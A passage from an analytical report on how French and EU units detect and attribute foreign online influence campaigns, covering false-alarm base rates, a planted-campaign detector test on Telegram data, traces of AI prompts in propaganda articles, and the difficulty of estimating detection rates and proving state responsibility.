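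Neither test shows how often D3lta would wrongly connect genuine people. The unrelated pairs were chosen at random, so few of them can have resembled the nurse and the campaign. Twitter had already judged every account in the Venezuelan data to be fake.

### Why most flags can be wrong

False alarms matter so much because fake accounts are usually a small minority. Suppose that 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are fake, and that a detector catches 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the real accounts. It will flag 950 fakes. But 1 percent of the 999,000 real accounts is 9,990, so the share of flags that are right is

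$$\frac{950}{950 + 9{,}990} \approx 0.087,$$

or about 9 percent. More than nine in ten of the flagged accounts belong to real people, even though the detector sounds excellent.

One remedy is to require a second clue. If a second detector had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently of the first, about 903 fakes and 100 real accounts would trigger both, and 90 percent of those flags would be right. This is the statistical case for combining text, timing and infrastructure. But detectors often make mistakes about the same accounts. Supporters watching the same television debate will post similar things at the same moment, so a text detector and a timing detector may both flag them. They are much less likely to share a private server, so checking infrastructure helps more than adding another measure of similarity.

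### A test with planted campaigns

Nobody knows how many campaigns on a real platform have escaped notice, so it is hard to measure what a detector misses. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by planting their own campaigns in a copy of real data. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. They then inserted between 5 and 20 fake channels into two-week stretches of this material. A language model wrote the fake channels' posts, which were mostly ordinary news with an invented story among them.

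Five detectors were tested on 20 kinds of campaign, in three versions each. The scores below are AUC values. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random campaign channel higher than a random genuine one, so a perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

| What the detector compares | Favourable case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels paste the same post | 0.36–0.53 when each channel rewords it |
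| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 when channels post together | 0.42–0.54 when posts are hours apart |
| Overlapping words | 0.86–0.93 for reworded stories with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 for vague stories without them |
| Meaning | 1.00 at four campaign posts per channel a day | 0.87–0.94 at one vague post a day |

A detector of shared links worked perfectly when the posts carried the same link and was useless otherwise. The older signals therefore work only against an operator who makes no effort to avoid detection. Comparing the meanings of posts, the principle behind D3lta, worked far better. It found every campaign that posted four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

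The respectable score of 0.87 for the quietest campaign does not reflect the base-rate problem. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would usually have found none from the campaign. To catch eight of the ten fakes, the detector also had to flag about 32 genuine channels (16.6 percent of them), so only one flag in five was right. Fakes made up about 5 percent of the channels in this test. If they had been one in a thousand, as in the example above, fewer than one flag in 200 would have been right.

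The detectors also made more mistakes with some groups of channels than with others. For the quietest campaign, the detector flagged about 30 percent of what the study calls alternative-geopolitics channels and 27 percent of pro-Iranian ones, but 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. During the June war, the word-overlap detector flagged 62.5 percent of Israeli channels, the highest share of any group, though there were only eight of them. Channels that relay the same few sources look like a campaign. A state unit that relied on such a tool without checking its errors could investigate some political communities much more than others.

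In a further experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram run entirely by language-model agents. Each of 100 agents imitated a real channel, and agents also ran the added campaign channels. Every detector failed. The comparison of meanings, which had been perfect on the same sort of campaign in real data, scored about 0.6. The supposedly independent agents wrote so alike that the typical channel was about 40 times more similar to its neighbours than in reality, and the campaign did not stand out.

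This probably exaggerates the danger, because one model, Qwen2.5-72B, played every agent, whereas real people use many different models or none. The campaign channels also posted more ordinary news than in the first experiment, which made them harder to find. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because if more genuine users let AI write their posts, those posts will vary less and campaigns will stand out less.

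When agents simulating genuine channels could see the campaign's posts, 10 to 15 of them began repeating its story in their own words, and the detector then flagged many of them as members of the campaign. A campaign that persuades people therefore makes its own accounts harder to distinguish from its audience. Text alone cannot show which accounts belong to the campaign, but the age of an account or the order in which the posts appeared might.

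### Can detectors recognise AI text and deepfakes?

People are bad at spotting machine-made content, although looking for it directly would be simpler. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites an accuracy of 50 to 52 percent for human readers of AI text, where guessing would give 50. It also describes automated detection as unreliable, especially for short texts, and most social media posts are short.

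Software can do much better when it is trained on examples of what it has to detect. Antonakaki and Ioannidis trained a simple classifier on character patterns to separate their simulated posts from real posts by the same channels. It reached an AUC of 0.96 in both English and Russian. Part of that score came from differences in subject matter, since the same method scored 0.66 on real posts from an earlier period. But the classifier was trained on thousands of examples from the one model it had to recognise. A unit facing a new campaign does not know which model the operators used, and they can change it.

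For videos, VIGINUM worked with PEREN, a French government centre for digital expertise, on what Brillant called a "meta-detector" of deepfakes. A user enters a video's address, and the program runs about half a dozen open-source detectors on the video and returns a probability that it is authentic. VIGINUM published the code in 2025, and organisations in South Korea have since improved it. Brillant admitted that the tool was imperfect but gave no error rates. Combining several detectors should reduce random mistakes, but not mistakes they all make, for instance because they were trained on the same older fakes.

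Detection could in principle be unnecessary if either the AI tool or the platform labelled generated videos, but Brillant said this was not happening. Some media organisations were thinking of labelling authentic footage instead, which he thought was the wrong way round.

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated content could not prove foreign interference, because domestic groups use AI too. The Dutch election study found hundreds of AI images from domestic parties and their supporters. AI content also does not have to deceive anyone. Brillant said VIGINUM often sees humorous AI images rather than deepfakes at election time, because people who smile at a picture are more likely to share it.

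### Instructions left in the text

Generated content can also leave evidence that human writers would not. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,646 French articles from 84 fake news sites with 2,385 articles by journalists from the regional press group that publishes *Ouest-France*. VIGINUM and the Insikt Group, Recorded Future's research arm, had linked the fake sites to Storm-1516.

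They first had a language model search the articles for traces of the instructions used to generate them. It found traces on 50 of the 84 sites, in 238 articles, or about 9 percent of those searched. Of these, 115 contained the writing model's comments on its task, 81 stated a role it had been assigned, such as an expert with 30 years' experience, and 42 contained stray English, which is weaker evidence than a comment on the task. The total is approximate because nobody checked the search against human judgement.

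The best find was a checklist that the model had left at the end of an article about Jeffrey Epstein, showing how the text met ten instructions. These included rewriting a source article in French, removing references to other media, condemning President Macron and Ukraine's leaders, and writing positively about Putin. The checklist included a note that one instruction, about France's economic problems, did not fit the article, which suggests that the operators used a standard list for every article. DC Weekly's operators had been similarly careless. ScienceBlog's *AI supercharges Russian propaganda machine without losing its punch* reports that in one of their leaked prompts they asked for "a cynical tone" about NATO and American politicians.

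Icard and colleagues then looked for the effects of the ten instructions in the whole collection. About 11 percent of sentences in the fake sites' articles contained quotations, compared with 32 percent in the real newspapers, which fits the instruction to leave out other media. Nearly 10 percent of the fake sites' articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 percent of the genuine ones. The fake articles were also vaguer, more opinionated and more negative. These patterns support the idea that the instructions were widely used, but they don't prove it, because propaganda written by humans would probably also quote less and be more negative.

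The study also used a method called RAIDAR to try to identify the model. RAIDAR assumes that a language model asked to rewrite a text changes it less if it was written by a machine than if it was written by a human. The researchers had seven models rewrite both collections and measured the changes with Levenshtein distance, which D3lta also uses. The Insikt Group had suspected three models based on Meta's Llama 3, and all three changed the propaganda less than the journalism. But two Mistral models did too, and one of them showed a larger difference than any Llama model. The result is consistent with Llama 3 but does not single it out. Since anyone can download these models, even a certain match would reveal little about who ran them.

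All this work began with sites that others had already exposed, so it does not measure how well leaked instructions would reveal an unknown campaign. Such leaks could still help, because an analyst can search the web for a leaked phrase, and a recurring checklist could connect sites that share no articles. However, an operator who read the articles before publishing them would remove most of these clues.

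### What the units can see

How well a unit detects campaigns depends on the data it can get. Platforms know which devices and network addresses an account uses, so they could often tell at once that one person runs twenty accounts. VIGINUM sees only public data, which is hard to collect in bulk without an API, an interface through which a platform supplies data directly to other people's software. When a deputy asked in April what access VIGINUM had, Brillant answered that only TikTok and Google, for YouTube, opened their APIs to it, and that this access covered advertising. He complained that the other platforms were deliberately slow. He said VIGINUM did "something else" instead, but did not explain what.

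The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is of limited help. It obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections. Brillant argued that a network of 25,000 coordinated fake accounts is such a risk, so VIGINUM can contribute its expertise when Arcom, the French media regulator, investigates a platform under the act. Article 40 of the act also lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from the largest platforms to study these risks. But it is meant for independent research projects, and a security service cannot rely on it to follow an election from day to day.

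Access is uneven in other ways. Telegram moderates little, yet Antonakaki and Ioannidis could download every message that 195 of its public channels had published over six months. A platform may look worse than another partly because outsiders can study it more easily, and the large amount of material that units detect on X may partly reflect this.

Until France dropped the rule in February 2026, VIGINUM was also limited to platforms with more than five million monthly visitors. The rule presumably kept the unit to places that were clearly part of public debate. But Richard and colleagues had already described in 2023 how an operation can start elsewhere. Small communities prepare material in their own language on one platform, and others then translate it and post it where the target audience will see it. Under the old rule, VIGINUM could follow a chain of pivots to a small platform and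 have to stop there, just before reaching the first publisher.

The data protection authority and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, agreed to the change. It also lets VIGINUM store data for longer, which should help analysts compare a new site with older ones, since operators now build infrastructure to last. VIGINUM can now search more places, but the largest platforms can still refuse it API access.

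### What is left to look for

Units will probably catch fewer and fewer campaigns by looking for identical posts and regular bot schedules, because operators are already moving away from plain copying. *PromptPasta* (2025), by Alethea, a company that sells protection against such networks, describes at least 400 X accounts that used language models to produce slightly different versions of the same messages in support of the Trump administration. Alethea still found the network, which fits the Telegram experiment's finding that a campaign that posts a great deal remains visible to anyone who compares the meanings of its posts. An operator can avoid this by posting less, but then gives up much of the volume that made AI attractive.

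Generated content has weakened infrastructure clues the least. Storm-1516's sites need domains however well a model writes, and an operator who creates hundreds of them has many chances to reuse something that links them. The main threats to these clues are better security among operators and the use of private contractors, who were already a problem before generative AI.

AI companies hold evidence that did not exist a few years ago. They can connect an account to the text it requested, which a unit working from open sources cannot do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia and promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Operators can avoid leaving such evidence with a provider by running a model on their own computers,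 as the Insikt Group believes Storm-1516's network does. Public units have no general right to see a provider's records, so they mostly depend on what the companies choose to disclose.

The units also use AI. D3lta's embeddings come from a neural network, and VIGINUM's activity report for 2024 had a section on improving detection with AI. VIGINUM's *Défis et opportunités de l'intelligence artificielle dans la lutte contre les manipulations* argues that AI could strengthen defences against operations at every level of sophistication. In 2026 VIGINUM set up a centre of excellence in AI to build new tools, and it is working with other French institutes to measure whether platforms' recommendation algorithms favour certain content.

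These tools are probably most useful for sorting. A model can search thousands of articles for leaked instructions, as Icard and colleagues used one to do, or group a million posts by meaning overnight. But because fake accounts are so rare, a person still has to check the results before a unit reports anyone to a platform, and the search for a quiet campaign can easily produce more false leads than a small staff can follow.

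## What share of campaigns do the units detect?

Nobody knows what share of campaigns the units detect, because calculating it requires the total number of campaigns, and a unit can only count the ones it found. If a unit announces 200 campaigns one year and 300 the next, there may have been more campaigns, or it may have hired more analysts. The published counts are still worth understanding because officials quote them as evidence of both the threat and their own success. Campaigns that outsiders found give some idea of what the units miss.

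### What the counts include

The EEAS recorded 540 incidents in 2025. They involved 10,500 channels (websites and social media accounts) and about 43,000 "observables" (single pieces of content, such as a post or a video), an average of about 80 observables per incident. Ukraine was the target of 112 incidents and France of 107.

In its activity report for 2024, VIGINUM recorded 259 inauthentic phenomena and linked 174 of them to foreign interference. The Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan took its figure of 174 since 2021 from this report, but the report gives that number under the heading "In 2024", so the longer period is almost certainly a mistake. This makes Brillant's figure of around 300 operations in 2024 less puzzling, though it is still higher than both 174 and 259.

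VIGINUM could link 174 of the 259 cases of suspicious activity it noticed, or 67 percent, to a foreign actor. The other 85 may have been domestic, or foreign with too little evidence to show it. The 67 percent is not a success rate, because it excludes any campaigns VIGINUM did not notice.

VIGINUM also counted 25 operations against French elections in 2024, 14 around the European vote and 11 around the early parliamentary vote. It counted 43 against the Paris Olympics between April 2023 and September 2024. Adding these to the 174 would probably count many operations twice, since the periods overlap. Adding VIGINUM's figures to the EEAS's would also count operations twice, because both track Storm-1516 and Matryoshka.

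Comparing the counts is no more reliable, because the thing being counted keeps changing. In May 2024, 1,686 X accounts posted 5,187 messages accusing French police of killing protesters in New Caledonia, and VIGINUM treated this as part of one operation. For the 2026 municipal elections, it counted four campaigns. Dhiver told Pédech that one of them, Hydras Danbau, had more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 websites. Another consisted of all Matryoshka's fake news reports about the elections, which imitated five media organisations. In April, Roche still put the total at "four or five", depending on how one counted, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 68* (2026).

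Six months later, the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, said that "about a hundred operations" had targeted the 2027 presidential election since the summer, as reported by David (2026) in *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d'opérations » numériques d'ingérences étrangères*. A rise from four to a hundred is hard to believe if both figures measure the same thing, even though a presidential election probably attracts more interference than a municipal one. The municipal count grouped everything from one information manipulation set together, while the minister may have counted each operation separately. If so, Storm-1516 alone could account for a good part of the hundred.

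The fairest comparison is probably between one unit's counts of the same set's operations at different times. VIGINUM's May 2025 report lists 77 Storm-1516 operations from August 2023 to early March 2025, or about four a month. The April 2026 total of more than 160 means about six a month since then. The rise could partly reflect more searching, as VIGINUM recruited 24 people during 2024 and had 56 staff at the end of that year.

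### Where the units look

The EEAS calls its data a "selective, time-bound sample". The sample contains activity that public reporting or independent analysis has already associated with foreign manipulation, so it probably leaves out campaigns that nobody has yet suspected.

The sample also includes only incidents with signs of Russian or Chinese involvement. The EEAS attributed 29 percent of the 2025 incidents to Russia and 6 percent to China. It left the other 65 percent unattributed but found signs that they were coordinated with Russian or Chinese infrastructure. Yet VIGINUM had identified 423 accounts with links to Azerbaijan in campaigns against France in 2023 and 2024. It is more likely that the EEAS was not looking for such campaigns in 2025 than that they had all stopped.

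The platforms are even less evenly represented. The EEAS recorded content on 19 of them, but 88 percent of it was on X. It attributes this to the networks of coordinated accounts on X, the ease of creating fake accounts there, and researchers' easier access to data than on most other large platforms. The last reason concerns detection, so X's share may partly reflect how easily researchers can find campaigns there.

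Differences in access could greatly distort the share of activity that analysts find on each platform. Suppose a campaign publishes 100 posts, 50 on X and 50 elsewhere. Analysts with good access to X find 44 of the posts there, but only 6 of the others. X then accounts for 88 percent of the posts they found (44 of 50), although the campaign published only half its posts there. Nobody knows whether the real imbalance is that large, but it would be consistent with the EEAS figure. The EEAS notes that many incidents aimed at Ukraine and Eastern Europe appear on Telegram, and that campaigns aimed at African countries often use Facebook.

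In 2024, VIGINUM could collect data from 16 named platforms, including Telegram, TikTok and Discord but not Substack. It could not collect from closed groups or private messaging services, and it had to delete what it collected within four months. France has since removed the size threshold used to draw up that list, so VIGINUM's counts may rise after February 2026 even if foreign operators do nothing new.

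Analysts also find familiar operations more easily. Of the four campaigns that VIGINUM identified around the municipal elections, two came from sets it already knew, Storm-1516 and Matryoshka. The other two, Hydras Danbau and Rokh Solis, were new, which is an encouraging sign that VIGINUM can also detect unfamiliar operations. But if half the sets it caught in one election were new, it probably had not known about most of the operators capable of interfering. There may well be others it has not found, though four cases are too few to estimate how many.

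### Who found the major campaigns first?

Outsiders regularly find campaigns without the units' help. Qurium, a digital-security organisation, published its investigation of Doppelganger in September 2022 and was among the first to describe it. The Russian volunteer collective antibot4navalny began investigating Matryoshka, and CheckFirst and Reset Tech extended the investigation. VIGINUM's report on the operation, *Matriochka* (2024), built on their findings.

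The table covers six well-known campaigns. It gives the date each one was detected or, if the finder didn't report that, the date the finding was published.

| Campaign | Early finder | Date | What happened then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger | Independent researchers, including Qurium | September 2022 | Publication |
| Portal Kombat | VIGINUM | September–December 2023 | Detection and analysis |
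| Storm-1516 | Unclear | Late 2023 | VIGINUM began following it |
| Matryoshka | antibot4navalny, then CheckFirst and Reset Tech | By June 2024 | Publication |
| Rokh Solis | VIGINUM | March 2026 | Detection |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI | August 2026 | Publication |

There is a good case that VIGINUM detected two of the six campaigns. Portal Kombat had 193 websites when VIGINUM investigated it, some dating from as early as 2013, but most of the older ones were for Ukrainian and Russian readers. VIGINUM noticed the network as its focus was shifting to countries that supported Ukraine, which is a respectable result for a unit that monitors French public debate.

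The Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report* dates the detection of Rokh Solis to March 2026. One of the deputies targeted by the operation has said in the Assemblée nationale that VIGINUM raised the alarm on 9 March, and that press articles then linked the operation to the company BlackCore. Journalists therefore added to a discovery the state had already made. But the operators may have been active for some time. Pédech mentions similar operations in Angola, Togo and Scotland, and during New York's 2025 mayoral election, all places that VIGINUM had no reason to watch.

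Matryoshka was an unusually easy campaign for outsiders to find because its operators wrote to journalists and fact-checkers and asked them to investigate its fakes. VIGINUM counted several hundred targeted accounts in more than sixty countries. The speed with which journalists and fact-checkers found Matryoshka is therefore weak evidence of how quickly they would find a campaign that avoided them.

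The Burke Institute case is more worrying for the units. The supposedly Israeli institute publishes a "sovereignty index" that favours Russia. OpenAI traced AI-generated posts to accounts that it later banned. The users of those accounts had asked ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian. OpenAI called the campaign "new and previously unreported", although the institute's website had existed since February 2025, about eighteen months before OpenAI published its findings.

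Anyone who checked could have seen much of the deception. OpenAI reviewed 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some with the wrong author's name. According to *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, at least three people on the institute's list of experts had worked with the council, an American think tank, and none of them had heard of the institute. But few people had a reason to check, because the posts typically drew few views. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that the institute has rejected a *Le Monde* article based on OpenAI's findings. OpenAI could not establish how the institute and its apparent representatives in Israel were related to the users in Russia.

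AI companies can also miss parts of a campaign. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company had first reported a year earlier and that had returned with content aimed at Africa and the United Kingdom. This time the operators also tried to make videos with other companies' tools, and OpenAI could not confirm which ones.

The first organisation to report a campaign may not have been the first to discover it, however. VIGINUM followed Storm-1516 for well over a year before publishing a full report on it. It tracked 11 information manipulation sets in 2024 but published detailed reports on only a few of them that year. A European unit could have known about the Burke Institute and kept quiet to avoid alerting the operators. If a unit has published nothing about a campaign, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it missed the campaign or was still investigating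 it.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake with a method called *capture-recapture*. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If 40 percent of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 40 percent of the fish in the lake. The same method could work for campaigns if two groups searched for them independently.

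Suppose that in one year a unit finds 40 campaigns, outside researchers find 30, and 12 campaigns are on both lists. The outsiders' list can serve as a test of the unit, which found 12 of their 30 campaigns, or 40 percent. If the unit did equally well with all the others, its own 40 campaigns are 40 percent of the total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

The two lists contain 58 distinct campaigns, so about 42 of the estimated 100 would have gone undetected. The estimate is rough because a few more or fewer matches between the lists would change it a lot. The estimated total would be 80 if 15 campaigns appeared on both lists, and 133 if 9 did.

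The calculation also assumes that the two groups work independently. In practice they share tips, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the unit's detection rate look too high. Suppose there are really 100 campaigns, and the outsiders tell the unit about 8 of the 18 it had missed. The unit's list grows to 48, and 20 campaigns are now on both lists. The estimated total becomes 48 × 30 / 20 = 72, so the unit seems to have found 67 percent of all campaigns when it has found 48 percent.

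Even without any tips, the estimated total will be too low if both groups mostly search X. Both will find the noisy campaigns there and miss the ones in closed groups, so their lists will overlap heavily. The estimate can be too high when the two look in very different places. An AI company mainly finds campaigns that use its own models, so its list might have little in common with a unit's even if together they had found nearly every campaign.

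Someone would also have to decide which entries describe the same campaign. Matryoshka, Operation Overload and Storm-1679 are names for the same operation, and an analyst who did not know this could record three campaigns and no overlap. Similarly, matching would be difficult if one group counted an operation as a single campaign and another counted it as 160. The EEAS stores its incidents in a standard format for exchanging information on threats, which should make matching easier. But a fair comparison would also need the units' unpublished cases, so only the units or someone with access to their files could make one.

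A rough detection rate would still be useful. France published a weekly bulletin during the municipal campaign, and Roche told the deputies that finding nothing was itself interesting information. How much it reveals depends on the share of campaigns the unit usually misses. A unit that detects 40 percent of campaigns has a 60 percent chance of missing any particular one, so a week with no findings would be weak evidence that nothing was happening. But if there were five campaigns and the unit's chances of detecting each were independent, it would miss all five only about 8 percent of the time.

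A detection rate that simply counts campaigns would still treat them all as equally important. Missing one as large as the campaign that Romania recognised late in 2024 could matter more than missing fifty that hardly anyone saw. VIGINUM has developed a score, VIGISCORE, that could help to distinguish between them. It estimates the risk that an operation will have an impact, based on the techniques involved, the spread across platforms and communities, and the political context. It excludes the platforms' performance figures, such as views, because VIGINUM cannot check them. A detection rate for high-scoring campaigns would be more informative than one for all campaigns, though the unit can only score campaigns it has found.

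### Evaluating capability instead

Because results are so hard to measure, evaluators often examine whether an organisation has the skills and procedures it needs. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, published a framework for this by James Pamment in 2022. The framework covers many activities, including monitoring, threat assessment and attribution, and has four tools:

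- **Objectives** compare the work with policy goals, norms or an ideal model.
- **Indicators** break those objectives into specific things that an evaluator can measure or describe.
- **Risk assessment** uses threat scenarios to look for weaknesses.
- **Process maturity** looks at how well organised and efficient the work is.

In *Operationalising the Framework for Evaluating Capability against Information Influence Operations*, Sörensen and Pamment (2023) tried the tools on the courses that Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency gives to other organisations. The agency wanted to know whether the courses built capability across the whole of society. Sörensen and Pamment compared the curriculum with national policy, interviewed experts and surveyed people who had taken the courses. They used participants' self-assessments and test results from the course coordinator to judge whether participants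 had learned what they were meant to.

This can reveal problems such as a course with too little practical work or an important group that nobody is training. It does not measure whether the agency, or anyone it trained, then detected more campaigns. Sörensen and Pamment evaluated process and performance, which they distinguish from evaluating effect. Evaluating effect may require a measurement from before the activity began, and for detection it would also require knowing how many campaigns there were to find. A unit with trained staff, clear procedures and good equipment could still miss most campaigns.

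One way to measure a unit's detection rate is to test its analysts on a known number of planted campaigns. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested software this way by planting fake channels in a copy of real Telegram data, and a unit could do the same with its analysts without showing the public anything false. The test would give a detection rate only for the kinds of campaign the evaluators planted.

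## How long does attribution take, and how certain is it?

VIGINUM's analysts can link an operation to an information manipulation set in six hours if they already know the set, but sometimes need two and a half months if it is new. Brillant gave deputies both figures in April 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale, but did not say how long a typical case takes. Neither figure includes the time a government takes to publicly name whoever runs the set, which may add well over a year.

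### Known and unknown sets

Analysts attribute an operation to a known set mostly by comparing it with the set's earlier operations. VIGINUM has followed Storm-1516 since late 2023, so its analysts have a long record of the set's websites, accounts and habits. If a cloned campaign website appears, they can check whether it shares technical features with earlier Storm-1516 sites and whether the usual paid influencers spread it. They don't have to work out again who is behind the set, because whatever they concluded earlier also applies to the new operation.

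A quick match also repeats any mistake in the earlier attribution. A rival operator could imitate Storm-1516, whose habits VIGINUM has described publicly. Copying the style of its videos would be fairly easy, but publishing from the same servers or using the same influencers would be much harder. A quick match is therefore most convincing when it is based on shared infrastructure.

Analysts have nothing to compare a new set with. They have to trace the activity back to the first publisher, decide which accounts and sites belong together, and show that the activity meets the four French conditions for foreign digital interference. Operators slow them down with what Roche called anonymisation chains, according to the Assemblée nationale's record of the March hearing. These chains pass a connection through several services to hide where it started. The Rokh Solis inquiry fits the longer figure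 fairly well, since VIGINUM raised the alarm in early March 2026 and pointed to an Israeli company in June.

The EEAS found that Russian operations in 2025 tended to attack political leaders months before a vote, exploit domestic disputes during the campaign, and target the voting process in the last weeks. If a new set appeared only in those last weeks, analysts who needed two and a half months could finish long after the vote.

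### From clues to proof

The standard of proof rises as a case passes from VIGINUM to the intelligence services and then to ministers. Analysts can group accounts and sites if they presume that one actor runs them, but Roche said in March that the state must be "absolutely certain" of what it says in public.

Germany's attribution of Storm-1516 gives some idea of what a government accepts as proof. On 12 December 2025 the German Foreign Ministry summoned the Russian ambassador and said that Russia had used Storm-1516 to try to influence the federal election of 23 February. *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged election interference and cyberattacks* (Issel and Blackburn, 2025) describes an unfounded corruption story about Robert Habeck, the Greens' leading candidate, and videos of supposed Leipzig ballot papers with the far-right AfD missing.

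According to Insurance Journal's *Germany Summons Russian Envoy Over Surge in Cyberattacks* (2025), officials said they had traced two significant social media campaigns to Russia by following financial transactions and communications. In some cases they found direct links to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. VIGINUM could not have done this, because payments and private messages are not open sources.

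The ministry expressed no doubt. In remarks carried by The Moscow Times (2025), its spokesman said that intelligence analysis had allowed Germany to "prove Moscow's responsibility". But outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is, because they have only the officials' description of it. Press accounts also differ on how directly the GRU was involved. Insurance Journal reports that the government had clear evidence of GRU involvement in both Storm-1516 and a 2024 cyberattack on German air traffic control. The spokesman, as quoted, attributed the cyberattack to the GRU but Storm-1516 to "Russia".

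The government also had particular organisations in mind: a movement called Doppelkopfadler ("double-headed eagle") and a Moscow institute, the "International Center for Political Expertise", according to heise online's *Taming the Problem Bear*. TASS (2025) reported that the Russian ambassador rejected the accusations, but he would presumably have done so even if they were true.

For attribution, Germany seems to have used a procedure that it first developed for hacking. *Cyberangreifer benennen, globale Normen stärken* (Grienberger, 2023) describes this national procedure, which the government introduced in 2021 because cyberattackers are often hard to identify and can deny responsibility. The government later used it to blame the GRU for breaking into email accounts in an attack on the Social Democrats' party executive, citing reliable information from its intelligence services (Bundesregierung,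 2024). Ukrinform's *German MFA summons Russian ambassador over national security threat* mentions two national attributions in December 2025, probably one for the air traffic attack and one for Storm-1516.

Officials told heise online that attribution had recently become easier. They also said that information sharing between agencies often depends on individual judgement rather than a system, which could delay a case even when someone in government already has the missing evidence.

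Germany named Russia 292 days after the election. Officials spent part of that time investigating, since they said they had examined ten cases between July 2024 and July 2025. If they had their proof by July 2025, the government spent about five more months checking it, agreeing on a response or waiting for a suitable moment. Outsiders cannot tell which took longest.

France had already blamed Russian actors for Storm-1516 in May 2025, and in June Spahn (2025) wrote in *Die russische Propaganda wirkt* that Russia had used forgeries on a large scale to influence the German election. An independent analyst can reasonably accept a lower standard of proof than a government, because she can publish a well-supported judgement without having to summon an ambassador or prepare sanctions.

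There was also a plausible political reason not to name Russia before the vote, though I know of no evidence that it decided the matter.

One of the ten cases involved fake videos about Annalena Baerbock, then foreign minister. If her own ministry had attributed them during the campaign, it would have been accusing Russia of interfering on behalf of her opponents.

### Three operations compared

The table lists the main steps for three Russian or Russia-aligned operations. "By" marks the latest possible date for a step, which may have happened much earlier. A dash means the table gives no date for a step, though it may still have happened.

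| Step | Doppelganger | Portal Kombat | Storm-1516 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known activity | By September 2022 | 2013 (oldest websites) | August 2023 |
| Early outside report | September 2022 | – | – |
| State investigation or report | – | September–December 2023 (VIGINUM's investigation) | May 2025 (VIGINUM's report) |
| Political attribution | With the sanctions, at the latest | With the sanctions, at the latest | May 2025 (France), 12 December 2025 (Germany) |
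| EU sanctions | By March 2026 (Social Design Agency, Struktura) | By March 2026 (Tigerweb, a linked company) | By March 2026 (John Mark Dougan) |

News outlets disagree even about when Storm-1516 began. Issel and Blackburn date it to 2023, and DW to 2024. VIGINUM's list of its operations starts in August 2023, so 2024 is too late, and it began earlier still if DC Weekly was part of it.

About 21 months passed between the first operation on that list and France's public accusation. VIGINUM was already following the set by late 2023, so detection took only a few of those months. France may have spent the rest gathering proof, watching the operation to learn more, or deciding whether to speak. The last operation on the list dates from early March 2025, so France published only about two months after it.

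Sanctions require another political decision. The EEAS explains that the EU can impose them only if it can identify the responsible actors and their conduct falls under an existing sanctions regime. The member states then have to agree unanimously, so one reluctant government can hold up a listing however good the evidence is.

### What the EEAS means by "unattributed"

The EEAS attributed 35 percent of its 2025 incidents to Russia or China. It left the other 65 percent, about 350 incidents, unattributed despite signs of coordination with the two countries' known networks.

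Some European governments may still know who was behind some of those 350 incidents. In March 2026, three months after Germany had said it was certain, the EEAS still described Storm-1516 as a "non-attributed Russia-aligned" set. If it classified the set's incidents the same way, the 65 percent includes cases that at least one government considers solved. The EEAS does not explain the difference. It may leave such accusations to member states or want firmer evidence that one organisation controls the whole set.

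The EEAS also sorts the channels that spread the material by how close they are to a state. Among the roughly 3,000 channels that appeared most often in its data, it found:

- 2.5 percent were official state channels, such as a ministry's account.
- 7 percent were outlets that a state controls, such as RT.
- 4.5 percent were *state-linked*, meaning that they hide their connection to a state but the EEAS attributes them to it.
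- 86 percent were *state-aligned*, meaning that they act in line with a state's known networks but the EEAS has not attributed them.

"Linked" is therefore a claim about who is behind a channel, while "aligned" describes how it behaves. A channel that repeatedly appears in the same incidents as Russian state media may be a covert Russian operation, but it may also belong to a contractor with several clients or to someone who agrees with the material and reposts it.

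The EEAS's findings show why shared amplification is weak evidence of common control. It found Russian and Chinese networks amplifying each other's content, but considered this mostly opportunistic. It also found that a rented bot network on X promoted both Matryoshka, which is Russia-aligned, and Spamouflage, which is China-aligned. An analyst who took a shared amplifier as proof of a shared owner would attribute both operations to one organisation.

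The boundary between the two categories is also unclear in the figures. By the percentages above, 14 percent of the channels fall into the three attributed categories. Elsewhere in the report, the EEAS puts these categories at 9 percent, 7 for Russia and 2 for China, and describes the other 91 percent as state-aligned. The lower figure would make sense if the EEAS had counted the state-linked channels as unattributed. Most of the channels are unattributed either way, but the exact share depends on a distinction that the EEAS does not apply consistently.

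### Contractors, security and generated text

A campaign is harder to trace to a state when the state hires a private company to run it. The EEAS describes a market in which states plan and finance campaigns, and intermediaries and contractors carry them out. Some of the suppliers are criminals. In 2025, European police arrested seven people and dismantled a network behind 49 million fake accounts, which customers used to hide their identities. Tracing an account to a supplier like this identifies the seller, but not which of possibly thousands of buyers used the account.

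Every intermediary adds a connection that investigators have to prove. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that a company ran certain accounts, 90 percent sure that a particular client hired the company, and 90 percent sure that a government directed the client. If the three judgements are independent, their confidence in the whole chain is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.73,$$

or 73 percent. That would be enough to justify further investigation, but it falls well short of the certainty Roche demanded. Analysts can be right to state the first connection firmly and refuse to state the last one.

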